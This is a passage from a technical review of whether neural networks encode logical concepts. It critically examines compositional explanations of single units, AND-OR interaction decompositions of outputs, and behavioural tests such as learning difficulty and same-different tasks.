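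The ten formulas with "and not" have the same problem, although they look more like logic. A unit that detected muddy water directly, by its colour and texture, would also match "water and not blue".

### Word rules in a text classifier

The second network in the study performs natural language inference. It classifies whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). One part of the network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, two layers of 1,024 ReLU units process the pair, and a final layer scores the three answers. Mu and Andreas examined the second ReLU layer using 10,000 sentence pairs.

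The concepts here were facts about the whole sentence pair, such as "the hypothesis contains 'sleeping'" or "the premise contains a plural noun". They covered the 2,000 most common words, the parts of speech, and four levels of word overlap between the two sentences. Another operator, "neighbours", stood for any of the five words closest in meaning to a given word. A unit counted as active when its output was above zero, and the analysis excluded units active on fewer than 500 pairs.

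Many units matched crude rules about words. One was active when the hypothesis mentioned eating, sitting or sleeping, and it pushed the classifier towards "contradiction". Another was active when the two sentences had a high overlap, and it pushed the classifier towards "entailment". A third responded to "nobody" in the hypothesis. These shortcuts often give the right answer on this dataset because of how people wrote its sentences. Other researchers had found that classifiers rely on such shortcuts, and the new result was that single units correspond to some of them.

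The formulas can be too narrow even when a unit's general role seems clear. The formula for unit 870 mainly requires that the premise contain "man" but not "woman" and that the hypothesis not contain "man", though it also has clauses for "eating" and "dancing". Mu and Andreas illustrate the unit with two pairs. The formula is true for one and false for the other, which has a premise about "a guy" and a hypothesis about "a woman", yet the unit is more active on the second pair (29.31). The unit may respond to a mismatch in gender, which the formula only approximates by listing words.

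This unit's weights in the final layer are 0.040 for contradiction and −0.046 for entailment. For the pair about the guy and the woman, it therefore raised the score for contradiction relative to entailment by 29.31 × 0.086, or about 2.5. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the unit multiplied the odds of contradiction over entailment by about 12. The network relies on this unit here, but not on the formula, which is false.

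### Accuracy and copy-paste examples

Mu and Andreas also tested whether the network was more accurate when units with a better fit were active, by measuring its accuracy on the inputs that activated each unit. Accuracy rose with IoU in the scene classifier (a correlation of 0.31) and fell in the text classifier (−0.60). They attribute the difference to the formulas' vocabulary. The labels in ADE20K name things that matter for recognising scenes, whereas a rule about single words is nearly always too simple for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The correlations don't show that the units caused the successes or errors, since many other units are active on the same inputs.

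Mu and Andreas tested the formulas more directly by using them to predict mistakes. They picked units with a large weight for some class and edited inputs by hand to switch those units on or off. They call the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples because the edits are visible changes, such as pasting in an object or adding a word. The unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to "swimming hole", and making the water in a picture blue changed the network's prediction to "grotto". Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", because a unit that favoured "clean room" also responded to ice.

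The same approach worked on sentences. The premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" entails "The ladies are cooking". Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the premise neither entails nor contradicts, and the network wrongly classified the pair as a contradiction. It made the same error when they added "near a couch" to a hypothesis about women sitting round a table, as expected from another unit's formula.

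These successes are better evidence than a match on existing data, because the formulas predicted the effect of new inputs. But the edits change the input rather than the unit, so they also affect every other unit sensitive to blue water. The blue-water edit also misled several other scene classifiers, which don't contain this unit. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of bias in the training images. The igloo edit didn't carry over to other classifiers. It's unclear how often such edits fail. In NeurIPS's reviews of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), a referee complained that this part had "tantalizing examples, but no large-scale measurements".

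### How much beam search misses

Another referee worried that the search might miss better formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) settled this question for formulas of up to three concepts. Its labelled data had 1,198 concepts, which allow about 15 billion such formulas. Ordinary beam search scores about 54,000 of them for each unit.

Their algorithm finds the best formula without scoring every one. For each partial formula, it calculates a ceiling, the highest IoU any extension could reach if the overlap were as large as possible and the union as small as possible, and a floor, a score that an extension is sure to reach. It discards any partial formula whose ceiling is below another's floor. This never removes the best formula, because the ceiling is never an underestimate. Pixels with only one label keep the estimates tight, since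 an OR adds their counts and an AND removes them. For ResNet-18, the search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

The table compares the two methods on the last convolutional layer of three scene classifiers. The IoU columns show averages over only the units where the methods gave different formulas.

| Network | Units with different formulas | IoU, beam search | IoU, optimal |
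|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Beam search often returned the wrong formula, but it lost very little accuracy. Most of the wrong formulas contained different concepts from the correct ones. The greater worry is that a published formula may contain one set of concepts when a formula with different concepts would have an IoU a few thousandths higher.

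Sometimes the two formulas had exactly the same score. For one unit, beam search found "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", and the optimal search found "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". These formulas give different results only for a ball pit in a dining room, which no picture in the dataset shows.

"Optimal" also has a restricted meaning. The search adds one concept at a time and uses each concept only once, so it can't return the XOR of two concepts, "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", which uses each concept twice. A unit that computed XOR perfectly would get some other formula and a mediocre score.

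Since even the best formulas have a low IoU, the search can't be the main reason for the poor fit. The threshold accounts for some of it. If a unit's active region covers 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel lies inside the concept. But most of the active pixels lie outside the formula's region. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, applied the original method to ResNet-18 with three-concept formulas. On average, a formula covered only 15% of the unit's active region and was false in the other 85%.

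### What chance alone would score

Mu and Andreas report that the rise in IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 is statistically significant. But with a perfect search, the score couldn't have fallen, because formulas of up to ten concepts include all the single concepts. Mu and Andreas also scored each formula on the same pictures they had used to choose it. To find out how much of the fit comes from training, one has to run the same search on units that have learned nothing, such as those of an untrained network, or on random mixtures of trained units.

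A rough calculation gives the chance level for a single formula. Suppose that the active region covers a share p of all pixels, the formula covers a share c, and the two are unrelated. The expected IoU is then about

pc / (p + c − pc).

With p at 0.5%, this is at most 0.005 for any c, well below an average of 0.06 or 0.10. The true chance level is higher, because the program picks the best of many formulas and neighbouring pixels tend to be active together, but it would have to be many times higher to account for the scores.

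A lower threshold gives a very different result. If the active region covers a third of all pixels and the formula covers half, chance alone gives an IoU of 0.25. La Rosa and colleagues faced this problem when they extended the method to weaker activity. They clustered each unit's non-zero activities into five ranges and fitted a separate formula of up to three concepts to each range. To make this practical, they estimated each formula's best possible score before calculating the real one. On the highest activities, this shortcut reduced the average number of formulas to score per unit from 39,656 to 129.

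| Activity range | Average IoU | Units with a "default" formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The least informative formulas get the best scores. In the lowest range, nearly every unit received a formula such as "black or blue or grey", which is true of much of any picture. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the program on untrained networks, it returned formulas of this kind for every range. They therefore call these formulas default labels, which the search returns when a unit's activity is random.

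This comparison is also some of the best evidence for the method. In the trained ResNet-18, the two highest ranges had no default labels, so training must have tied strong activity to more specific things. La Rosa and colleagues report which formulas the untrained units received but not how well those formulas fitted, so it is unclear how much of the 0.09 in the top range is due to training.

A formula can also score well by chance in text classifiers. If it is true of every sentence pair, its IoU equals the share of pairs on which the unit is active. Mu and Andreas found a formula with an IoU of 0.586 for one unit, by far the highest of their illustrated examples. It essentially requires the premise to contain a noun and the hypothesis not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Nearly every premise in such a dataset contains a noun, so a unit active on somewhat more than half of all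 pairs would get about this score whatever it responded to. Mu and Andreas label the unit "unclear".

### Different thresholds, pictures and words

The choice of threshold affects both what a formula is about and how well it fits. As La Rosa and colleagues extended the range from the highest activities to lower ones, colours became more common in the formulas and objects less common. One unit matched streets at every level, in more specific settings as its activity rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Of the 128 units they inspected, about 85% matched unrelated things somewhere in their full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found using only the highest activity. Researchers can't ignore the weaker activity, because blanking out any one of the five ranges changed between 10% and 14% of the network's answers.

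*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces human labellers with a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects in pictures. A user can type in any list of words, and the model marks where each one applies. On the ADE20K pictures, formulas based on these outlines fitted the highest activity about as well as formulas based on human labels (0.079 against 0.070), but the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their concepts. Sometimes the difference was trivial, as when "CD player" became "video player". In other cases, the pictures shared an obvious pattern that no word in either vocabulary described.

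La Rosa and Gilpin also examined a network trained to identify bird species. When they used scenes from ADE20K, the concepts that best fit strong unit activity included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are higher than almost any in the scene classifiers. The units presumably responded to the pool tables in those pictures, but a concept of a pool table can't help a network identify birds. A high IoU therefore doesn't show that a formula is relevant to the network's task. The formulas made more sense when the researchers used pictures of birds and a vocabulary of species, colours and body parts. In a survey, 100 people rated these formulas 4.30 out of 5 for relevance, and rated those based on ADE20K 1.51.

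*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tested units' labels on new pictures instead of reusing the data that produced the labels. It gave each label to an image generator and measured how often the generated pictures activated the unit more than ordinary control pictures did. For output units, whose correct labels are known, this happened about 98% of the time or more with the correct label and less than half the time with a random one. For hidden units near the end of a ResNet-18, it happened 93% of the time with labels from two automatic methods and 61% of the time with labels from a third. In some other networks, the third method's labels did no better than chance.

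So some labels predict how a unit responds to new pictures. But the test is lenient, because a unit that responded to anything blue would also prefer pictures of the sea to random ones. Only one of the methods Kopf and colleagues tested can produce formulas, and they restricted it to single concepts. An image generator could make pictures of both blue and brown water, which would test "water and not blue" much more strictly.

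### The dispute over concepts in single units

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that classifiers probably learn some human concepts, but that the evidence that they store each one in a single unit is weak. By Freiesleben's definition, a part of a network represents a concept if it meets two conditions similar to what we have called matching and use.

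On the first condition, Freiesleben finds the numbers in Network Dissection unimpressive. The best example has an IoU of about 0.30, and Bau and colleagues don't justify their cut-off of 0.04 for saying that a unit detects a concept. Even in the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units pass this cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Some concepts match many units, up to 37 for "airplane".

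An IoU of 0.30 is a better match than it sounds, because two regions of equal size with that score each cover 46% of the other. But the objection to the cut-off is strong. At an IoU of 0.04, again with regions of equal size, 92% of the unit's active region lies outside the concept. Calling such a unit an airplane detector would be misleading, even if it overlaps with airplanes far more than expected by chance.

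Freiesleben names several defenders of the view that single units represent concepts. Olah and colleagues generated the images that most strongly activate each unit, and concluded that units store separate concepts and that the arithmetic between units can be seen as logical reasoning. The philosopher Tim Räz finds the evidence compelling, though he too wants a wider range of methods.

The defenders' best evidence is a comparison between individual units and random mixtures of them. Replacing a layer's units with an equal number of independent mixtures preserves the layer's information. If the individual units had no special connection with human concepts, the mixtures should match labels just as well. Bau and colleagues found that the match became worse as they rotated the units into mixtures. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), concludes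 that units are "significantly more interpretable than expected" for an arbitrary choice of directions in the layer.

This result refutes the idea that people merely read concepts into arbitrary numbers, but it doesn't answer Freiesleben's objection, because units can match concepts better than random mixtures do and still match them poorly. The comparison also used single concepts, and repeating it with formulas would be more informative because a flexible formula might fit a random mixture nearly as well as a real unit.

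The two sides disagree less about the second condition. Freiesleben points out that removing supposed concept units has had modest effects, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept. They add that the lack of a formula doesn't prove the concept is absent.

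## Decomposing a network's output into AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University looks for logical concepts in a network's output rather than in single units. They hide parts of an input, record how the output changes, and rewrite the output as a sum of effects. Each effect is assigned to a set of parts, such as the eyes, nose and mouth of a face. The group calls a set with a large effect a symbolic concept. By 2024, it counted more than 30 papers on the approach.

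### The effect of a combination

Suppose an input has n parts, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of a picture. To find out what a set T of parts contributes, an experimenter keeps those parts and masks the others, replacing each with a fixed *baseline value*, such as its average over the dataset. Let v(x_T) be the network's output for this masked input. The output is usually the log odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class.

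The interaction effect of a set S is then

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(x_T),

where |S| is the number of parts in S, also called the interaction's *order*. The sum runs over every subset of S, including S itself and the empty set. John Harsanyi introduced the formula in game theory in 1963, and Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, applied it to deep neural networks (DNNs). Writing v(a) for the output when only part a is visible, the formula gives

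I(a) = v(a) − v(∅)

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅).

The joint effect is whatever the separate effects don't explain. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", for example, the last three words together mean "calm down". Ren and colleagues therefore expect them to have a joint effect that disappears when any one of them is masked.

For any set T, the effects of all its subsets add up to v(x_T). For each smaller set L inside T, v(x_L) appears in this sum once for every set S that contains L and lies within T. It has a plus sign if S has an even number of parts outside L and a minus sign if it has an odd number. There are equally many sets of each kind, so the v(x_L) terms cancel and only v(x_T) remains.

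The proof holds for any function, including an untrained network or a table of random numbers. An input with 10 parts has 1,024 masked versions, and the formula uses 1,024 effects to reproduce their outputs. The group calls this exact fit "universal matching", but it covers only masked versions of one input. The fit can't be evidence of logic in a network, because it could never fail. The algebra doesn't guarantee, however, that a few effects will be large and the rest close to zero.

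### Why OR needed a term of its own

Suppose a network outputs 1 when a condition is true and 0 when it is false, and that masking a part makes its feature absent. Four simple conditions then have these effects:

| Condition | a only | b only | Both | I(a) | I(b) | I(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a or b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a and not b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
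| a xor b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

An AND of two parts has one non-zero effect. An OR has three, one for each part and a joint effect of −1 that corrects for counting the same evidence twice. "A and not B" also has a joint effect of −1, so a negative interaction may mean either that one part cancels the other or that both provide the same evidence. The number of effects becomes unmanageable when an OR has many parts. For example, "at least one of these ten patches is blue" has 1,023 non-zero effects, all +1 or −1.

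Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, therefore added OR interactions, which contribute to the output when at least one part of S is visible. With N for the set of all parts, the formula is

I_or(S) = −Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(x_(N∖T)).

This is the earlier calculation with masked and visible parts swapped. OR now has one effect of 1, while AND needs three.

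Li and Zhang split each output into a part explained by AND effects and a part explained by OR effects. Infinitely many sets of effects fit the outputs when both kinds are used, rather than the single set that fits with one kind, so they choose the split with the smallest sum of absolute effects. For XOR, using only AND effects or only OR effects gives a total of 4. The best split has an OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of −1, which totals 2 and can be read as "at least one, minus both". Li and Zhang also allow a small error in matching the outputs, which reduces the total further.

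But the procedure uses only the network's outputs, as pedagogical rule-extraction methods do, so it gives the same answer for every network that computes XOR.

### The four tests

Li and Zhang (2023), from the same group, also warn in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that an interaction might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. They reason that real concepts should be few, recur across inputs and networks, and consistently favour or oppose a class.

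The networks were trained to classify finished tic-tac-toe boards, indoor locations (from wireless signal strengths), handwritten digits, faces with and without glasses, birds versus background, and three-dimensional scans of objects such as motorbikes. Accuracy ranged from about 96% to 100%. Most pictures and scans were divided by hand into 8 to 10 parts, such as "nose" or "front wheel", because the number of possible sets of parts doubles with each added part. An interaction usually counted as salient if its effect exceeded 5% of the largest effect for that input.

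| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Salient interactions per input | About 20 to 80 |
| Transfer across inputs | Share of an input's salient interactions found among the 30 to 100 most common in its class | More than 60% to 80% |
| Transfer across networks | Share of one network's salient interactions that are also salient in another | 50% to 95%, against under 5% for random sets |
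| Discrimination | Share of inputs on which an interaction's effect has its more common sign | Usually above 80% |

Interactions transfer across inputs at a rate well above chance. Nine parts form 512 possible sets, so a random list of 100 would cover about a fifth of the salient interactions. In the motorbike scans, "light, front wheel and mid frame" had a positive effect in all five examples that Li and Zhang illustrate. But people had identified the front wheel in each scan, so they supplied the match between one motorbike's wheel and another's. As with the face rules that Rabold and colleagues extracted, it is unclear how much of this generality comes from the network.

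The overlap in interactions between pairs of networks is weaker evidence of shared internal logic than it looks. Interactions are calculated from outputs, so two networks that respond alike to masked inputs will share interactions whatever their hidden units do. The overlap, which was highest for the strongest interactions, does show that the networks respond similarly to inputs with missing parts, which high accuracy on whole inputs doesn't guarantee.

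The discrimination score can't fall below 50%, and an interaction that is salient on only one input automatically scores 100%. Li and Zhang reduce this problem by giving frequent interactions more weight. They compare inputs of the same class, so a high score means that an interaction acts consistently within that class. They would have to measure its effect on other classes too to show that it separates the class from them.

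These properties don't appear in every network. When Li and Zhang gave some of the wireless data random labels, the trained networks' interactions transferred less well between inputs and had less consistent signs. Adding noise to the inputs had the same result. In a third experiment, they coloured every bird blue and every background red, and networks trained on these pictures relied much less on combinations of parts, presumably because colour alone gave the answer. The effects still added up to the output in all three cases, so the tests can detect differences between networks that the exact fit can't.

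### When interactions are sparse

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that three conditions are enough to keep the number of salient interactions low:

1. No interaction involves more than M parts, where M is smaller than n.
2. On average, the output rises as more parts become visible.
3. Masking doesn't reduce the average output too sharply. With m′ parts visible, it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m visible, for some constant p.

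Under these conditions, the number of salient interactions grows roughly as a power of n, as long as positive and negative effects don't almost cancel. Ren and colleagues checked this with 1,000 sentences and three language models, masking 10 words per sentence:

| Model | Sentences meeting condition 2 | Average salient interactions | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 198 |
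| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 184 |

Both counts are well below the 1,024 possible sets. Sentences that failed condition 2 had more salient interactions, between 43 and 80 on average, but these interactions were still fairly sparse.

Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task, because the proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture. But none of the three conditions requires logic. A function that only adds a positive score for each visible part meets them all, with p equal to 1, and has no interactions between parts. A short list of effects can therefore describe a network with no AND in it. The language models had values of p between about 0.9 and 1.5, though this doesn't mean that they were just adding up words.

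Conversely, some logical functions aren't sparse. Ren and colleagues list parity (an odd number of 1s) among their exceptions, along with random noise in the output, large ORs and periodic functions. For 10 bits, parity has 1,023 non-zero AND effects, the largest in magnitude being −512. Ren and colleagues exclude parity as untypical of classification, but it is a Boolean concept, a chain of XORs, and Oskin's networks learned the most two-operand logic on it.

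*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026), the most recent study, replaces the three conditions with two. The average output must rise as more parts of the input become visible, and the size of each rise must change only gradually. Zhang, Ren and Lou tested image classifiers, a classifier of three-dimensional scans and language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, and larger models didn't have noticeably more or fewer. The 100 strongest effects for each input alone reproduced the outputs on all masked versions of that input with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit.

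The 100 effects are a small fraction of the 2,048 possible AND and OR effects per input in the image and language models. But some of the 100 are effects of single parts, which involve no logical relation. Comparing this fit with one that used only the single-part effects would show how much the combinations add.

### How interactions change during training

Comparisons with untrained networks give better evidence that training shapes the interactions. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that networks with random weights had mostly medium-order interactions. Early training removed these and left mainly low-order ones. Later training added interactions of increasingly high order, starting at about the time the gap between training and test error began to widen. The pattern appeared in classifiers of images, text and three-dimensional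 scans.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN*, asked which interactions generalise. They trained a second network on the test data and counted an interaction as generalisable if it was salient in both networks with the same sign. They divided training into three phases, in which the network first learns simple interactions that generalise, then more complex ones that generalise less well, and finally ones that rarely generalise.

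Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to an image classifier. More than 70% of the effect of single parts was generalisable, compared with about 33% for interactions among six parts. Zhang and colleagues describe only a strong association between complex interactions and overfitting, whereas He and colleagues call the non-generalisable interactions the "direct cause" of the gap between training and test error.

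The weaker claim is better supported. The output is a sum of interactions by construction, so any change in the output must appear as a change in some of them. Complex interactions are also harder to reproduce because they combine more outputs. An effect of order 6 combines 64 outputs, while one of order 2 combines four. If two networks' outputs differed by independent random amounts, their sixth-order effects would typically differ by four times as much as their second-order effects. Some of the drop from 70% to 33% could therefore arise without memorisation.

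### Baselines and parts

Every effect depends on what the experimenter puts in place of a masked part. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, illustrate this with the function w(p − 2)(q − 3), for an input with p = 3 and q = 4:

| Baseline for p and q | Effect of the empty set | I(p) | I(q) | I(p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | w |
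| 1 and 1 | 2w | −4w | −3w | 6w |

Both rows add up to the correct output, w. The first has a single AND, and the second has four effects, two of them negative. In general, m wrong baseline values can split one interaction into up to 2^m interactions.

No standard baseline works well everywhere. Ren and colleagues scored baselines on how much of the original interactions survived masking and how many new ones masking created, so lower scores are better. On handwritten digits, averages scored 0.30 and zeros 1.17. On small colour photographs, zeros did better, scoring 0.66 against 0.80 for averages. Grey or black patches can form edges that the network responds to. The group's own baselines, which a program adjusts to simplify the explanation, scored 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on the photographs.

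*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* acknowledges that sparsity depends on the baseline as well as the network, and proposes adjusting baselines within a small range to increase sparsity. The group argues that a wrong baseline breaks up a true pattern, so the simplest explanation should be the most faithful. This reasoning works if the network contains a simple pattern, as the function above does, but that is the question at issue. The four tests are less open to this objection because they used fixed baselines: averages for most datasets, zeros for the digits, and the centre of the scan for three-dimensional objects.

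The interactions also depend on how the input is divided into parts. If an annotator labels both eyes as one part, an AND between the left eye and the right eye becomes the effect of that single part. When Li and Zhang replaced their hand-drawn facial parts with regions found by a program, the interactions were still sparse. For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues divide an early layer's activations into 25 blocks and mask only the 10 most active ones, so the effects they measure describe the network's behavior while the other 15 blocks remain visible.

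The scale used to measure a network's output can create an interaction. Suppose two parts of the input each add 2 to log odds that start at 0. Their interaction is zero when the output is measured in log odds. Measured as probabilities, the same network's outputs are 0.50 with neither part, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.28.

### Does the network contain the concepts?

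*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* describes general criticisms of explanation methods that Ren and colleagues want to answer. Cynthia Rudin has argued that inaccurate explanations of a trained network can do harm when the stakes are high, and Ghassemi and colleagues have called reliance on such explanations in medicine a false hope. Ren and colleagues add that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same patterns of inference.

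The group replies that the interactions match the network's output however the input is masked, that few of them are salient, and that the salient ones transfer between inputs and act consistently. The first point does not support the group's case, because it is true of any function. The other points are findings that could have turned out differently, and they make the decomposition a useful summary of how the output depends on the chosen parts. The decomposition also predicts how masking a nose or a wheel changes the output. But the group's own objection to simple models applies to its AND-OR model, because that model is also fitted to outputs.

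Ren and colleagues write that a network with an AND interaction "does not use an explicit neuron" for it. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, say that networks encode such concepts only "implicitly". Zhang and colleagues attribute interactions to the whole network, and accept that ANDs and ORs are only one possible representation and aren't fully equivalent to the function the network computes. On this account, a network can have a strong interaction between a nose and a mouth even if no unit matches "nose and mouth" and no later computation uses that conjunction as an intermediate result.

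The same group has begun to apply interactions inside networks. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) tracks them from layer to layer. *Monitoring Primitive Interactions During the Training of DNNs*, by Ren, Zheng and colleagues, redefines them for the main components of a hidden layer's activity instead of parts of the input. An interaction between two such components would at least involve something the network computes, but it would still describe how the output responds to them together, and the AND might be computed in any later layer.

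## Behavioural tests: learning difficulty and transfer to new objects

An experimenter who chooses the training data can learn more from a network's outputs than someone who analyses a network that is already trained. If networks built concepts out of ANDs and ORs, they might learn concepts with short formulas sooner than concepts with long ones. If a network had learned a first-order concept, its answers should stay correct for objects that never appeared in training. Neither test examines the network's internals, so a network without logical components might produce the same results.

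### Short formulas and fast learning

Feldman (2000) showed that people have more trouble learning a Boolean concept when its shortest formula is long. In *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) looked for the same pattern in networks. They used objects with four true-or-false properties, such as "small" or "square". There are 16 such objects, and any set of them can be a category, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 categories. For each category they trained 25 networks with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units, about 1.6 million networks in all. They measured learning effort as the average error over all of training, so a category that networks learned quickly got a low score.

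The length of a formula depends on the operators available. This table counts the operators in the shortest formulas for two concepts in three languages, where NAND means "not both" and NOR means "neither":

| Concept | NAND only | NOT, AND, OR, NOR | NOT, OR, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| a xor b | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Carcassi and Szymanik compared learning effort with formula length in 358 logical languages. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was positive in every language, ranging from 0.22 to 0.77. Much of the variation came from whether the language had an operator for XOR or its negation. The correlation was much lower in languages that did, because such an operator gives short formulas to concepts that networks learn slowly. It was also higher in languages with more operators, perhaps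 because these languages give more concepts formulas of equal length.

So the order in which networks find concepts difficult looks like the order in a language of AND, OR and NOT. But other properties of a concept would produce a similar order. Call two objects neighbours if they differ in one property, which gives 32 pairs of neighbours:

| Concept | Operators, using AND, OR and NOT | Can a single unit compute it? | Neighbours with different answers |
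|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | yes | 25% |
| a xor b | 4 | no | 50% |
| at least two of a, b, c, d | 7 | yes | 37.5% |

The seven operators are those in "(a and b) or (c and d) or ((a or b) and (c or d))". "At least two" should be the hardest of the three concepts by formula length, but XOR should be the hardest by the other two measures. A network that only adds up weighted evidence, with no AND units, could still show a positive correlation between learning effort and formula length over all 65,536 categories. Comparing the learning effort for pairs of concepts like those in the last two rows would be more informative than the overall correlation.

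The measure in the last column has theoretical support. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* proves that, for networks with a certain symmetry, the error after gradient descent has a lower bound that depends on the target's noise stability, meaning how likely the right answer is to stay the same when the input is randomly changed. XOR over many features is very unstable, because changing any one feature reverses the answer. In *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions*, Franco found good agreement between a proposed complexity measure and how well networks generalised. Franco also noted an analogy with the energy of a magnet, which depends on whether neighbouring atoms point the same way.

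Networks have some bias toward simple functions even before training. Carcassi and Szymanik cite work by Mingard and colleagues in which small networks with random weights tended to compute functions that are true of very few inputs or of nearly all. Among functions true of the same number of inputs, the networks more often computed those with more compressible truth tables. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* uses Boolean functions as its model system because researchers can calculate how probable each function is before training and how the training examples change that probability. An untrained network has learned no logical operations, so a bias toward simple functions can't be evidence that a network has learned them.

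### Why large formulas can be easier than small ones

Tavares and colleagues tested much longer formulas than these. Besides the benchmarks on which their networks made no errors, they generated 110,000 random formulas with 10 to 100 variables. Each formula was an AND of many clauses, and each clause was an OR of three variables or negated variables, such as "x₂ or not x₅ or x₉". Fewer assignments satisfy a formula with more clauses per variable. For each formula, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 1 to 256 units. They counted a formula as learned only if a network classified every held-out assignment correctly.

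Small formulas were harder to learn. The networks learned none of the 10-variable formulas perfectly, and they needed more hidden units for the small formulas they did learn. Less constrained formulas were also generally harder. On formulas that encoded graph-colouring problems, average accuracy was always above 99.7%, but the share of formulas learned perfectly ranged from 26% to 100%. In the version published in 2025, Tavares and colleagues report that neural learning generalised better than purely rule-based and purely symbolic systems.

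If networks built up a formula clause by clause, a formula with 431 clauses should be harder to learn than one with 55. Tavares and colleagues suggest that small formulas may be hard because they have few satisfying assignments to learn from, and a simple calculation supports this. A random assignment satisfies a three-variable clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with 10 variables and 55 clauses has on average 1,024 × (7/8)⁵⁵, or about 0.7, satisfying assignments. Even when a formula can be satisfied, a network would see very few assignments that satisfy it.

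The number of literals an assignment makes true, totalled across all clauses, may also explain the pattern. This count is a cruder property than the formula, and one unit can compute it because it is a weighted sum of the inputs. A random assignment makes an average of 1.5 of the three literals in a clause true. A satisfying assignment never makes all three false, which raises the average to about 1.71 (12/7) if we treat the clauses as independent.

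| Formula | Expected count, random | Expected count, satisfying | Standard deviation, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, 55 clauses | 83 | 94 | 6 |
| 100 variables, 431 clauses | 647 | 739 | 18 |

The two averages are less than two standard deviations apart for the small formula and about five apart for the large one. A network that only counted would therefore do better on larger formulas and on more constrained ones, as the real networks did. Negative examples that violate just one clause have almost the same counts as satisfying assignments, so high accuracy on these, rather than on random negative examples, would show that a network does more than count.

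### "Same" and "different"

Two objects are the same if, for every property, one has it exactly when the other does. For a fixed list of true-or-false properties, this is a Boolean concept, an AND of negated XORs. But someone who understands "same" can apply it to objects with properties they have never seen before, so it is a popular test of first-order concepts. Ricci, who helped make the test prominent, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that whether two objects are the same is about the simplest question one can ask of an image that doesn't concern the image's features.

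The dispute over whether networks can learn the same-different relation intensified in 2018 with *Not-So-CLEVR*, by Kim, Ricci and Serre, and a companion paper by the same three researchers, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*. For the companion paper, they trained nine convolutional networks on 23 visual problems drawn with simple closed curves. The networks learned many of the spatial problems, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies in the middle, but did worse on every problem that required judging whether shapes were the same. The hardest problem required judging whether one shape was a mirror image of the other. The best network was close to chance on it after a million examples, whereas people had learned the same rule from about six.

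The 23 problems used different kinds of pictures, so Ricci and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They placed small square patterns of black and white pixels on a blank background and labelled the same pictures in two ways, by whether the patterns matched and by whether they lay side by side or one above the other. Every network learned the spatial task almost at once. On the same-different task, more than half of the training runs never rose above chance when the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, even with 20 million training images.

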